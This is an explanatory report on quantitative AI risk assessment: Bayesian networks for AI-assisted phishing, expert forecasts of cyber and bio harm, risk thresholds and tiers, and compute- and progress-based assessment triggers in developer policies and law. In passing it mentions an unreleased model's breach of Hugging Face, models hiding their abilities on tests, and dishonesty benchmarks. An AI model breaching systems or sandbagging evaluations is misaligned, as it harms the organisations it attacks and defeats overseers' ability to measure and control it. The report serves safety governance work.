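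### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages works if each estimate takes account of the stages before it, but gives the wrong result when several stages share a cause that the estimates ignore. A Bayesian network can represent shared causes. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact with a set of possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first.

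Suppose a criminal group has a 50 percent chance of getting unrestricted access to a capable AI model. With access, the group has a 90 percent chance of writing convincing fraudulent emails and an 80 percent chance of getting them past spam filters. Without access, the chances are 30 and 20 percent.

Overall, the group has a 60 percent chance of writing convincing emails and a 50 percent chance of beating the filters. Its chance of doing both is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 39 percent. Multiplying the two overall chances gives 30 percent, which is too low because access to the model makes each success more likely, so the two tend to occur together.

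An analyst can use the same network to answer other questions. If investigators learn that a group did both, the probability that it had access rises from 50 percent to 0.36 / 0.39, or about 92 percent. If better safeguards cut the chance of access to 10 percent, the chance of doing both falls to 12.6 percent. The analyst can also vary each input in turn to find which one affects the result most and so most deserves further testing.

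Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend such networks for judging when AI has made cyber risk intolerable. Their case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access to a system. They divide AI's effect on phishing into realistic content, personal targeting, automated infrastructure and the volume of attacks, each of which can supply nodes. Different kinds of evidence can inform each node, and experts can fill the gaps. In one experiment they cite, for example, 54 percent of people clicked on links in messages from an automated system, about the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing.

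Evidence on the number of attacks is harder to use. Observers counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as five years earlier. Criminals had other reasons to send more messages, so someone must still judge how much of the rise is due to AI.

Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts have to keep reviewing a network's structure as well as its numbers, because attackers change their methods. They warn that security companies may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products. They expect early networks to be small and to answer narrow questions.

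The SaferAI team's own network is simple, in that the probability for each stage depends only on a benchmark result and on success at the previous stage. The number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attack if attacks worked more often. A fuller network could include that link, but the experts would then have to estimate more.

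### Asking experts about the final harm

A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that adding up estimates for separate techniques and targets was worthwhile, because attacks might multiply once they became very profitable, and defenders would spend more once they were losing money. The commenter thought asking experts directly about the damage might be more informative, since they could account for these reactions in a single answer.

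John Halstead and Luca Righetti asked experts questions of this kind for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which the research organisation GovAI published in July 2026. A worm is a program that spreads itself from one computer to another. When the experts assumed that AI able to help build damaging worms was widely available, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

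The best-known forecast of this kind for biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. It asked them to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities or governments and companies took certain precautions.

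| Condition | Median expert estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5 percent |
| The same AI ability, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4 percent |

By these estimates, AI would make such an epidemic five times as likely, and the precautions would remove more than 90 percent of the increase. But the last row combines developers' safeguards with a screening law they don't control, so a developer couldn't attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

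Most of the experts had not expected AI to match the virologists before 2030, but later testing found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Although they misjudged the timing, their estimates of what would follow could still be right. The error suggests that a developer should tie such a forecast to a test result rather than a date, so that the 1.5 percent applies as soon as a model passes the test.

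A direct forecast is quicker to produce than a chain of estimates and can cover routes to disaster that nobody has listed, but it is harder to check. If one expert answers 0.5 percent and another 5 percent, the numbers don't show whether they disagree about how many people would try, how much AI would help, or how far a disease would spread. The cyber study could trace its largest disagreement to quantities such as the number of attackers. Using both methods would help because a large gap between the direct forecast and the product of the step-by-step estimates would mean that at least one of the two results was wrong.

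### How far to trust the numbers

There is little historical data to check either method against. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that the data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase caused by AI. Many victims never report their losses, and definitions of cybercrime keep changing. Even with perfect records, one year without a successful attack would hardly distinguish a 2 percent success rate from a 5 percent one. In the example with 20 attacks a year, the chance of such a year is 67 percent at the lower rate and 36 percent at the higher rate.

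There is even less historical data on catastrophes. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on attacks against the US power grid. A catastrophic attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid.

Asking more experts helps only a little if they share the same blind spots. With *n* experts whose errors have the same standard deviation *s* and a correlation *r* between any two, the standard deviation of their average is

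*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Averaging nine experts' estimates cuts the typical error by two thirds if their errors are independent, but by only about 25 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even a thousand experts would cut it by 29 percent. Experts who read the same threat reports and start from the same baseline probably make correlated errors. The errors of five simulated experts that all run on one AI model may be even more correlated, and their answers did vary less than the human experts' answers.

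The nine scenarios also do not add up to the total risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Any scenario the team left out in effect counts as zero risk, and the team favoured attacks that were already common. It gives self-directed AI agents attacking driverless cars as an example of a novel threat that could be missing. Rare, enormous losses are another gap, because experts find them hard to account for when estimating an average. A one in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $200 billion has the same expected cost as the $200 million a year in the example, but few governments would treat the two alike.

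These problems make it easy to read too much into a precise figure. An appendix to the cyber study gives the most likely ransomware loss to four decimal places of a dollar, but the range in the same row runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. Anyone who repeated only the first figure would badly misrepresent the finding. Publishing the range with every estimate would reduce this danger, though readers might still remember only the central estimate.

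The main reply is that levels already depend on the same guesses, which are left unstated. When OpenAI decides that a model "significantly" increases the risk of severe harm, someone must have judged, at least roughly, how much the model would help and how bad the result would be. Jackson and colleagues criticise developers' cyber thresholds for relying on such undefined words and for treating a model as risky on one side of a line and safe on the other. A developer that releases the model in the earlier example, with safeguards that block 80 percent of the help, accepts an extra $60 million in expected losses a year whether or not it does the calculation.

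Writing the numbers down lets other people dispute them. A critic might think that the safeguards block only 50 percent of the help, in which case the model adds $150 million a year instead of $60 million. Both sides can then see what they disagree about and how much it matters. People can also check the numbers against what happens. If an estimate implies that losses will rise tenfold and they don't rise at all, something in the estimate is wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to disprove.

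This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. Comparisons are usually more reliable than totals. If criminals in the example make 40 attacks a year instead of 20, all three expected losses double, but the safeguards still remove 80 percent of the loss that AI adds. A developer could therefore choose between two safeguards without knowing the number of attacks, but it would need roughly correct values for every factor to decide whether the total loss is acceptable. Comparisons can also be wrong if AI changes the number of attackers, which is one of the quantities on which the human and simulated experts differed most.

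## Risk thresholds and tiers defined by expected harm

A risk threshold is the largest estimated risk that a developer or regulator will accept. If one is set beforehand, a developer that estimates yearly losses of $260 million from cyberattacks, as in the earlier example, can tell whether that is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage.

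### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In the band between two such limits, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In the cyber example, better safeguards would prevent another $30 million in losses a year. A developer in the middle band would have to adopt them if they cost $20 million a year, and probably even if they cost $40 million.

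Some limits also become stricter as accidents get larger. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/*N*² for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable probability per year | Deaths × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

A limit on expected deaths alone would keep the last column constant, so it would allow the largest accident a probability of 1 in 10 million. The Dutch limit for that accident is 100 times stricter. An AI developer that worries most about catastrophes could likewise make the allowed probability fall faster than the number of deaths rises.

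### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. They also let a company express cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and put its effort where it prevents the most harm. With capability thresholds alone, a company might accept far more risk in one domain than in another without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it estimated is acceptable.

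Estimates of expected harm are unreliable, partly because the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

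The cyber example (20 attacks a year, $500 million lost per successful attack, and a 2 percent success rate without AI) shows how the second step could work. Suppose the limit on expected losses is $300 million a year, and let *p* be the success rate with the model's help. Without safeguards, the expected annual loss is 20 × *p* × $500 million, which reaches the limit when *p* is 3 percent. If safeguards block the model's help in 80 percent of attacks, the expected annual loss is (16 × 0.02 + 4 × *p*) × $500 million, which reaches the limit when *p* is 7 percent.

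The developer now has two capability thresholds. A model that raises the success rate above 3 percent needs those safeguards, and one that raises it above 7 percent needs better ones. Testers then look for results that correspond to 3 and 7 percent, so nobody has to re-estimate the yearly loss for each release. But the thresholds depend on the assumptions used to set them. If the cost of a successful attack rises to $700 million, the first threshold should move from 3 percent to about 2.1 percent, even though no model has changed. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues would also let companies compare a new risk estimate directly with the limit.

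They want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not determine them. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough evaluations. To make risk estimates harder to manipulate, they suggest that different assessors each judge one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it.

### The Oxford proposal for tiers

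*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into several categories of expected harm, perhaps "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". The memo came out of an expert meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A tier can cover different combinations of probability and severity. In the memo's example, an 85 percent chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95 percent chance of the lesser harm and a 5 percent chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable.

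Where modelling is possible, assessors would place a system in a tier by estimating the probability and severity of harm numerically. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a promising place to start, because organisations already report incidents and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. Where numerical estimates would be too uncertain, assessors would use scenarios instead. The top tier might represent a scenario that has fully come about, and lower tiers might represent partial signs of it. Assessors would use capability levels only as a last resort.

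The developer would decide in advance how to respond to each tier. One option is a risk budget, which lets the developer choose any safeguards that lower the estimated risk enough. The developer could compare a refusal method that costs $500,000 and cuts harmful help by 10 percent with other ways to get the same reduction. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards at each tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against safety. They also warn that if attackers can remove the safeguards, a very capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier regardless of what the developer adds.

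Assessors would classify a system before training, at checkpoints during training, after each later stage, and after release if the threats changed. A new jailbreak could move a released model up a tier even if its abilities stayed the same.

Jonas Schuett co-wrote both this memo and the 2024 paper. The memo is more ambitious in its use of numbers, but it doesn't reverse the paper's position. The paper predicted that risk thresholds would play a larger part as estimates improved, and the memo predicts that capability evaluations will remain the baseline.

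### What the EU Code requires

Markus Anderljung, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, was vice-chair of a working group for the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires signatories to set measurable "systemic risk tiers". Unlike Oxford's tiers, these must be defined by what a model can do, though signatories may add risk estimates. For risks outside a specified list, signatories may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

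Separately, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" rather than a number. Signatories must then explain why their criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Each signatory's framework must outline the safeguards for each tier and forecast when its models will pass the highest tier already reached. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has added safeguards or restricted the model, and then reassessed the risk.

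CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but have to choose before they decide on deployment. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts setting the threshold in advance with leaving the decision to a company's discretion around the time of release.

### Risk estimates in developers' frameworks

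Developers still decide mainly by capability. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' policies with the Code. Most of those with a framework described their thresholds in words. The exception was xAI, which set numerical limits on test results. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark. The institute found that xAI had not tied these limits to any threat scenario.

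Little had changed by 2026. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still most often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's levels refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but do not quantify that harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework with this wording 4 percent on setting a risk tolerance, and called for a maximum probability and severity in each domain.

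Anthropic comes closer with the verbal ratings in its Risk Reports, but its policy recommends "a strong argument" for safety instead of a numerical risk threshold. For known weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's separate framework, published to meet Californian law, also has tiers, including for cyber offence, but they are for evaluating capabilities.

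### When an estimate straddles the limit

Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. Suppose assessors put the yearly loss from cyberattacks at a median of $260 million, with a 90 percent range of about $60 million to $1.1 billion, and the limit is $300 million. If the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve (a lognormal distribution), its standard deviation is

*σ* = ln(1,100 / 260) / 1.645 ≈ 0.88.

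The mean is the median multiplied by *e* to the power *σ*²/2, or about $380 million. It is higher than the median because the largest possible losses are far larger than typical ones. The limit is ln(300 / 260) / 0.88 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations above the median, so the loss has about a 44 percent chance of exceeding it.

So the same estimate passes or fails depending on the rule:

| Rule | Result | Verdict | Highest median that would pass, with the same *σ* |
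|---|---|---|---|
| Median no higher than $300 million | $260 million | Pass | $300 million |
| Mean no higher than $300 million | $380 million | Fail | About $200 million |
| No more than a 10 percent chance of exceeding $300 million | 44 percent | Fail | About $97 million |

If a policy requires only that losses stay below $300 million, the developer can pick the first rule after seeing the results. Tiers of expected harm imply the second rule, because expected harm is a mean. The third rule suits a limit that society would find very harmful to exceed.

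Under the second rule, a developer can pass by reducing its uncertainty. If further research left the median at $260 million but narrowed the range to between $135 million and $500 million, the mean would fall to about $280 million, below the limit. This usefully encourages developers to improve their estimates, but it also rewards them for overstating their precision. The simulated experts in the SaferAI cyber study often gave ranges that were too narrow, which would have made a model look safer under this rule.

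Both the Oxford memo and the EU Code call for a safety margin. Caputo and colleagues would make it larger where measurements are less certain and where the tier is more dangerous. The Code requires signatories to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A developer could add a margin by adopting the third rule, or by keeping the median rule and lowering the limit to $200 million, and these choices would lead to very different release decisions.

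### Absolute and marginal risk

No safeguard on the model could bring the median down to $97 million, because criminals in the example cause $200 million in losses without any AI. If they doubled their attacks for unrelated reasons, those losses would reach $400 million and even a harmless model would exceed the limit. For risks that exist anyway, Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer a limit on marginal risk, the increase that AI causes. In the example, that increase is $60 million a year with safeguards. They would state the limit as an amount rather than a percentage, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in those from sharks.

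The increase depends on the baseline. Compared with a world without AI, the model adds $60 million in losses. If a competitor's model already brings losses to $250 million, the new one adds only $10 million. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models.

If the baseline moves with each release, risk can keep rising even though every release passes. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to $20 million to the losses that existing models make possible. If those losses start at $260 million, three releases that each add $15 million would all pass, and the total would reach $305 million. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it prevents this build-up because its principle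 does not allow a new system to add any risk.

Competition makes this problem worse, because if each company may count the harm it expects from its rivals' future models, all of them can behave recklessly because each expects the others to do the same. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe a related incentive in Anthropic's old policy, which let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on this exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot.

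Still, marginal risk matters to the decision. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model may prevent very little harm. Anthropic can make that argument in its Risk Reports but must also state absolute risk. As Williams and Freund note, the company could now report that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and proceed anyway. That seems better than reporting only marginal risk, because readers can at least see the total. A numerical limit would need a fixed baseline, such as the world before capable AI models. Otherwise, developers could meet the limit indefinitely while losses grew.

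### Who may set the limit

Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than developers to set the limit. Caputo and colleagues likewise want public deliberation and governments to determine how much risk is acceptable, although companies have most of the technical expertise and currently decide.

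Many regulators set risk thresholds by copying other industries, but those thresholds vary widely. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Regulators can also look at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, or weigh costs against benefits. Maritime regulators compared costs and benefits using a ratio of benefit to risk taken from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI if much of the benefit came from scientific discoveries that earned the developer little.

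A government could also limit total losses across developers, which no developer can do alone. If six developers each kept their added losses to $60 million a year, society might bear $360 million, or less if the same criminals merely switched between models. US launch regulators, who faced a simpler version of this problem, used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), but replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator that set a combined limit would have to divide it among competing companies and decide how much to leave for those that had not yet released a model.

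## Early warnings from test results, compute and elapsed time

Levels and risk limits work only if somebody assesses the model in time. Developers test at intervals, so a model in training can cross a threshold between tests. Some developers set triggers for a new assessment before a model reaches the danger level. A trigger can be a test result, a rise in computation or the passage of a set number of months. Lawmakers also use computation to decide which models need scrutiny.

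### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind adopted alert thresholds, which are test results set below a capability threshold. It planned to run "early warning evaluations" for its critical levels and to set each alert far enough below the critical level that a model would not reach that level before the next round of tests.

The right alert threshold depends on how fast models are improving as well as on what score is dangerous. Suppose a score of 70 on some test corresponds to the critical level, and scores rise by at most 5 points every three months. The developer tests every three months and needs another three to prepare safeguards. A model that scores just under the alert threshold can gain 5 points before the next test and 5 more before the safeguards are ready, so the threshold should be 60. If scores can rise twice as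 fast, it should be 50.

In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Google DeepMind's first critical level in cyberattack. The company concluded that the model was still below the critical level but that later versions might reach it in the foreseeable future, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. In November 2025, it judged that a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, was still below the critical level.

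The alert came at least half a year early, but this did little harm because the response was mild. A precautionary designation can restrict what customers do with a model, whereas an alert mainly creates work for the developer's staff, so developers can set alert thresholds low. But once every new model triggers an alert, it gives no further warning, and the developer needs a harder test with a new threshold.

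### Magic's pre-hazard threshold

Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, set its trigger even further from danger. Under its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024), Magic would begin a full programme of tests for dangerous abilities once a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If the tests weren't ready by then, it would stop developing the model until they were.

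This is a pre-hazard threshold, a conservative trigger based on general ability. Once a model solved half of a set of programming problems, Magic could no longer assume that its models were too weak to need dangerous-capability tests, though the score would not itself show that the model was dangerous. An ordinary benchmark is cheap to run, so a small developer can use one to put off expensive biology and cyberattack tests while its models are far behind the leaders.

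This trigger relies on a programming test, which may be a poor guide to other abilities. A model trained heavily on biology could become dangerous without doing well on LiveCodeBench. Leading models also passed 50 percent long ago, so the trigger can't help decide when to assess them.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Both kinds of test-based trigger work only when somebody runs the test. Anthropic used growth in effective compute to decide when to run tests. Under its 2025 policy, effective compute has risen by a factor of *K* if a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks as much as it would have with *K* times the training computation. A better algorithm can therefore raise effective compute fourfold without any extra computation.

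Anthropic planned to measure this during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, on a weighted mix of data from fields such as coding and science. The company called the method an open research question and warned that it might replace the metric.

From 2023, Anthropic required a new full assessment when effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one. Effective compute did not capture improvements made after initial training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. Anthropic had no good measure of these, so it used elapsed time instead and also required a new assessment after three months' worth of such improvements, even if effective compute had barely risen.

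In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. A developer that must start again every quarter will tend to choose quick automated tests over long laboratory trials.

### What happens when progress speeds up

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to rise by a factor of *k* is

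*t* = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months.

As an example of a normal rate of progress, Anthropic's current policy describes a year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, two years' progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). The table applies both rates to the rules that three developers previously used.

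| Rule | Months between assessments at 9-fold growth | Months at 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: every doubling | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, from 2023: every fourfold rise | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: every sixfold rise | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Unlike a calendar trigger, a compute trigger adjusts automatically to faster progress. At the normal rate, compute triples in six months. At double that rate, it triples twice, a ninefold rise, so the same six months covers twice as much progress.

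Anthropic's two triggers for an assessment complemented each other once the calendar interval was six months. If compute grew at the normal rate, the calendar trigger would come first, after 6 months, since the compute trigger would take 7.6. If compute grew twice as fast, the compute trigger would come first, after 3.8 months. With the old three-month interval, the calendar trigger would have come first in both cases, making the compute trigger redundant.

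A doubling in the pace of AI progress is a realistic case to plan for. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two.

The result also depends on what counts as effective compute. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computation had grown 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, together almost 12-fold. It informally estimated that improvements after pretraining added another factor of 3, for a total of about 35-fold a year. Effective compute would quadruple in 6.7 months at the 12-fold rate and in 4.7 months at the 35-fold rate. Two developers with the same rules and progress could therefore test at quite different times if only one counted improvements after pretraining.

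### The sixfold safety buffer

Anthropic's first policy also called for a buffer of six times effective compute between the point where tests gave a warning and the dangerous capability itself. If a model just avoided the warning at one assessment and its effective compute then grew fourfold before the next, it would still be a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 short of the dangerous capability.

At ninefold annual growth, a model takes 2.2 months to grow by a factor of 1.5. Anthropic later set an ideal time of about a month for completing an assessment, which would leave a little over a month to respond if training continued. If progress were twice as fast, the same growth would take 1.1 months, and the assessment would use up nearly all of that time.

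This arithmetic is hard to apply to a real test because testers have to know what a model with a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the danger level would score. Some abilities improve steadily with effective compute, while others may appear suddenly. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine precisely how large the buffer should be.

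It replaced the number with judgement. Testers had to forecast informally how much a model's results would improve with further training and better techniques before the next round of testing. They also had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available techniques improved surprisingly fast. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise.

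This was probably more honest than a precise buffer that nobody could justify, but it was harder to enforce. An outsider with the right data could have checked whether Anthropic had left a factor of six, but it is much more debatable whether Anthropic had made a reasonable informal forecast.

### What sets the timing now

Anthropic's 2026 policy has no compute trigger. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and separately analyzes models that change its assessment of risk between reports.

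Anthropic must produce such an analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. The second rule fills an important gap, because a developer may use its strongest model for months without releasing it.

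Since July 2026, a Risk Report can describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so its staff could prepare thorough reports without having to add very recent developments at short notice. But just before a new report appears, the last one may now describe the situation seven months earlier. In that time, effective compute would have grown 3.6-fold at the normal rate and 13-fold at double that rate.

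The separate analyses are meant to keep a dangerous model from going unnoticed because of such a gap. They depend on someone deciding that a model is "significantly" more capable or more dangerous. The 30 days for an internal model start only when Anthropic makes that decision, so the deadline moves back if the company is slow to notice. The old fourfold rule was imperfect, but it could require an assessment even when nobody was worried.

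### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used a cruder trigger, the number of arithmetic operations in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra duties, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

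In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for developers to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the same threshold to define frontier models.

A cluster of 100,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about 29.

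A count of training operations has practical advantages over a test. The developer can predict it before training starts, a model can't lower it by hiding its abilities, and regulators don't need to agree on what a dangerous result looks like. But a legal threshold is crossed only once, whereas Anthropic's rule called for another assessment after each fourfold rise. The legal threshold identifies models that deserve attention but doesn't measure how far they exceed it.

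Raw operations also leave out algorithmic progress, which effective compute is meant to include. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a third as many next year and 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. Models just below the law's fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶

This had already happened by the end of 2026. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some had used far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and not just more computation.

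The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds McCandlish's clarification that the figures include training after pretraining. If they excluded it, a developer could stay under the threshold by moving compute to a later stage. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶.

If Nesov is right, California's law still covers Anthropic as a company, because a developer needs only one training run above the compute threshold to qualify. But some duties, such as publishing a report when a new model is released, apply only to models above the threshold. Those duties could apply to a less efficient competitor's weaker model but not to a highly capable Claude model.

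The gap may widen. On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which is mainly about pretraining loss as a measure of progress. According to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even if it did not limit its own pace of research. Such a developer would never trigger the Californian or New York thresholds.

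According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach by an unreleased OpenAI model outside the scope of regulation.

Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. But the link between a model's ability and the size of the single training run that produced it has weakened. A threshold based on a company's total research computation would be harder to avoid by training efficiently, although it would be even less informative about any one model.

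Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the training compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. It had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's law. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes its training is more efficient, and he considers that reasonable. Outsiders can't easily check the efficiency claim, since developers usually keep their training compute secret.

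Cutting the compute threshold tenfold would immediately bring more models under the law, but if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the gains would cancel out the cut in about 25 months. If efficiency rose ninefold a year, that would take less than 13 months. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would also bring in more models that are no longer near the frontier. McCandlish suggests that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

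## Alarms triggered by the speed of progress

A rate-of-change alarm goes off when capability is rising too fast, even if no model has reached a dangerous level. It depends on how much test results change from one model to the next, unlike calendar and compute triggers, which determine when a developer tests its models again.

Suppose a developer's best model is 7 points below the danger level on some scale, and the developer needs four months to prepare safeguards. If scores rise by 14 points a year, the developer has six months and will be ready in time. If they rise by 28 points a year, it has three months and will be a month late. A designation based on the model's current score would be the same in both cases.

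The speed of progress matters most in AI research itself. Anthropic warns in its policy that if AI speeds up work on better AI, every other threat on its list could develop very quickly. A developer might then have too little time to prepare for weapons, sabotage and automated research one at a time.

### Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated research if its models could replace its research staff at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

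- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The new rate is also twice the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has seen without such help. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computation or general productivity.
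- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

Anthropic issued four new versions of its policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Its August Risk Report lists an updated research threshold among the changes since February. The July wording deals with several problems that a simpler rule would have.

The choice of baseline affects the risk of a false alarm. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared the growth of effective compute with the average from early 2018 to early 2024. But progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This change alone would have nearly doubled the rate of progress relative to an average that ended before then. Comparing the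 new rate with the fastest earlier one makes such a false alarm less likely.

It can also be unclear what has to double. Anthropic specifies that the pace of progress must double. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because it would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

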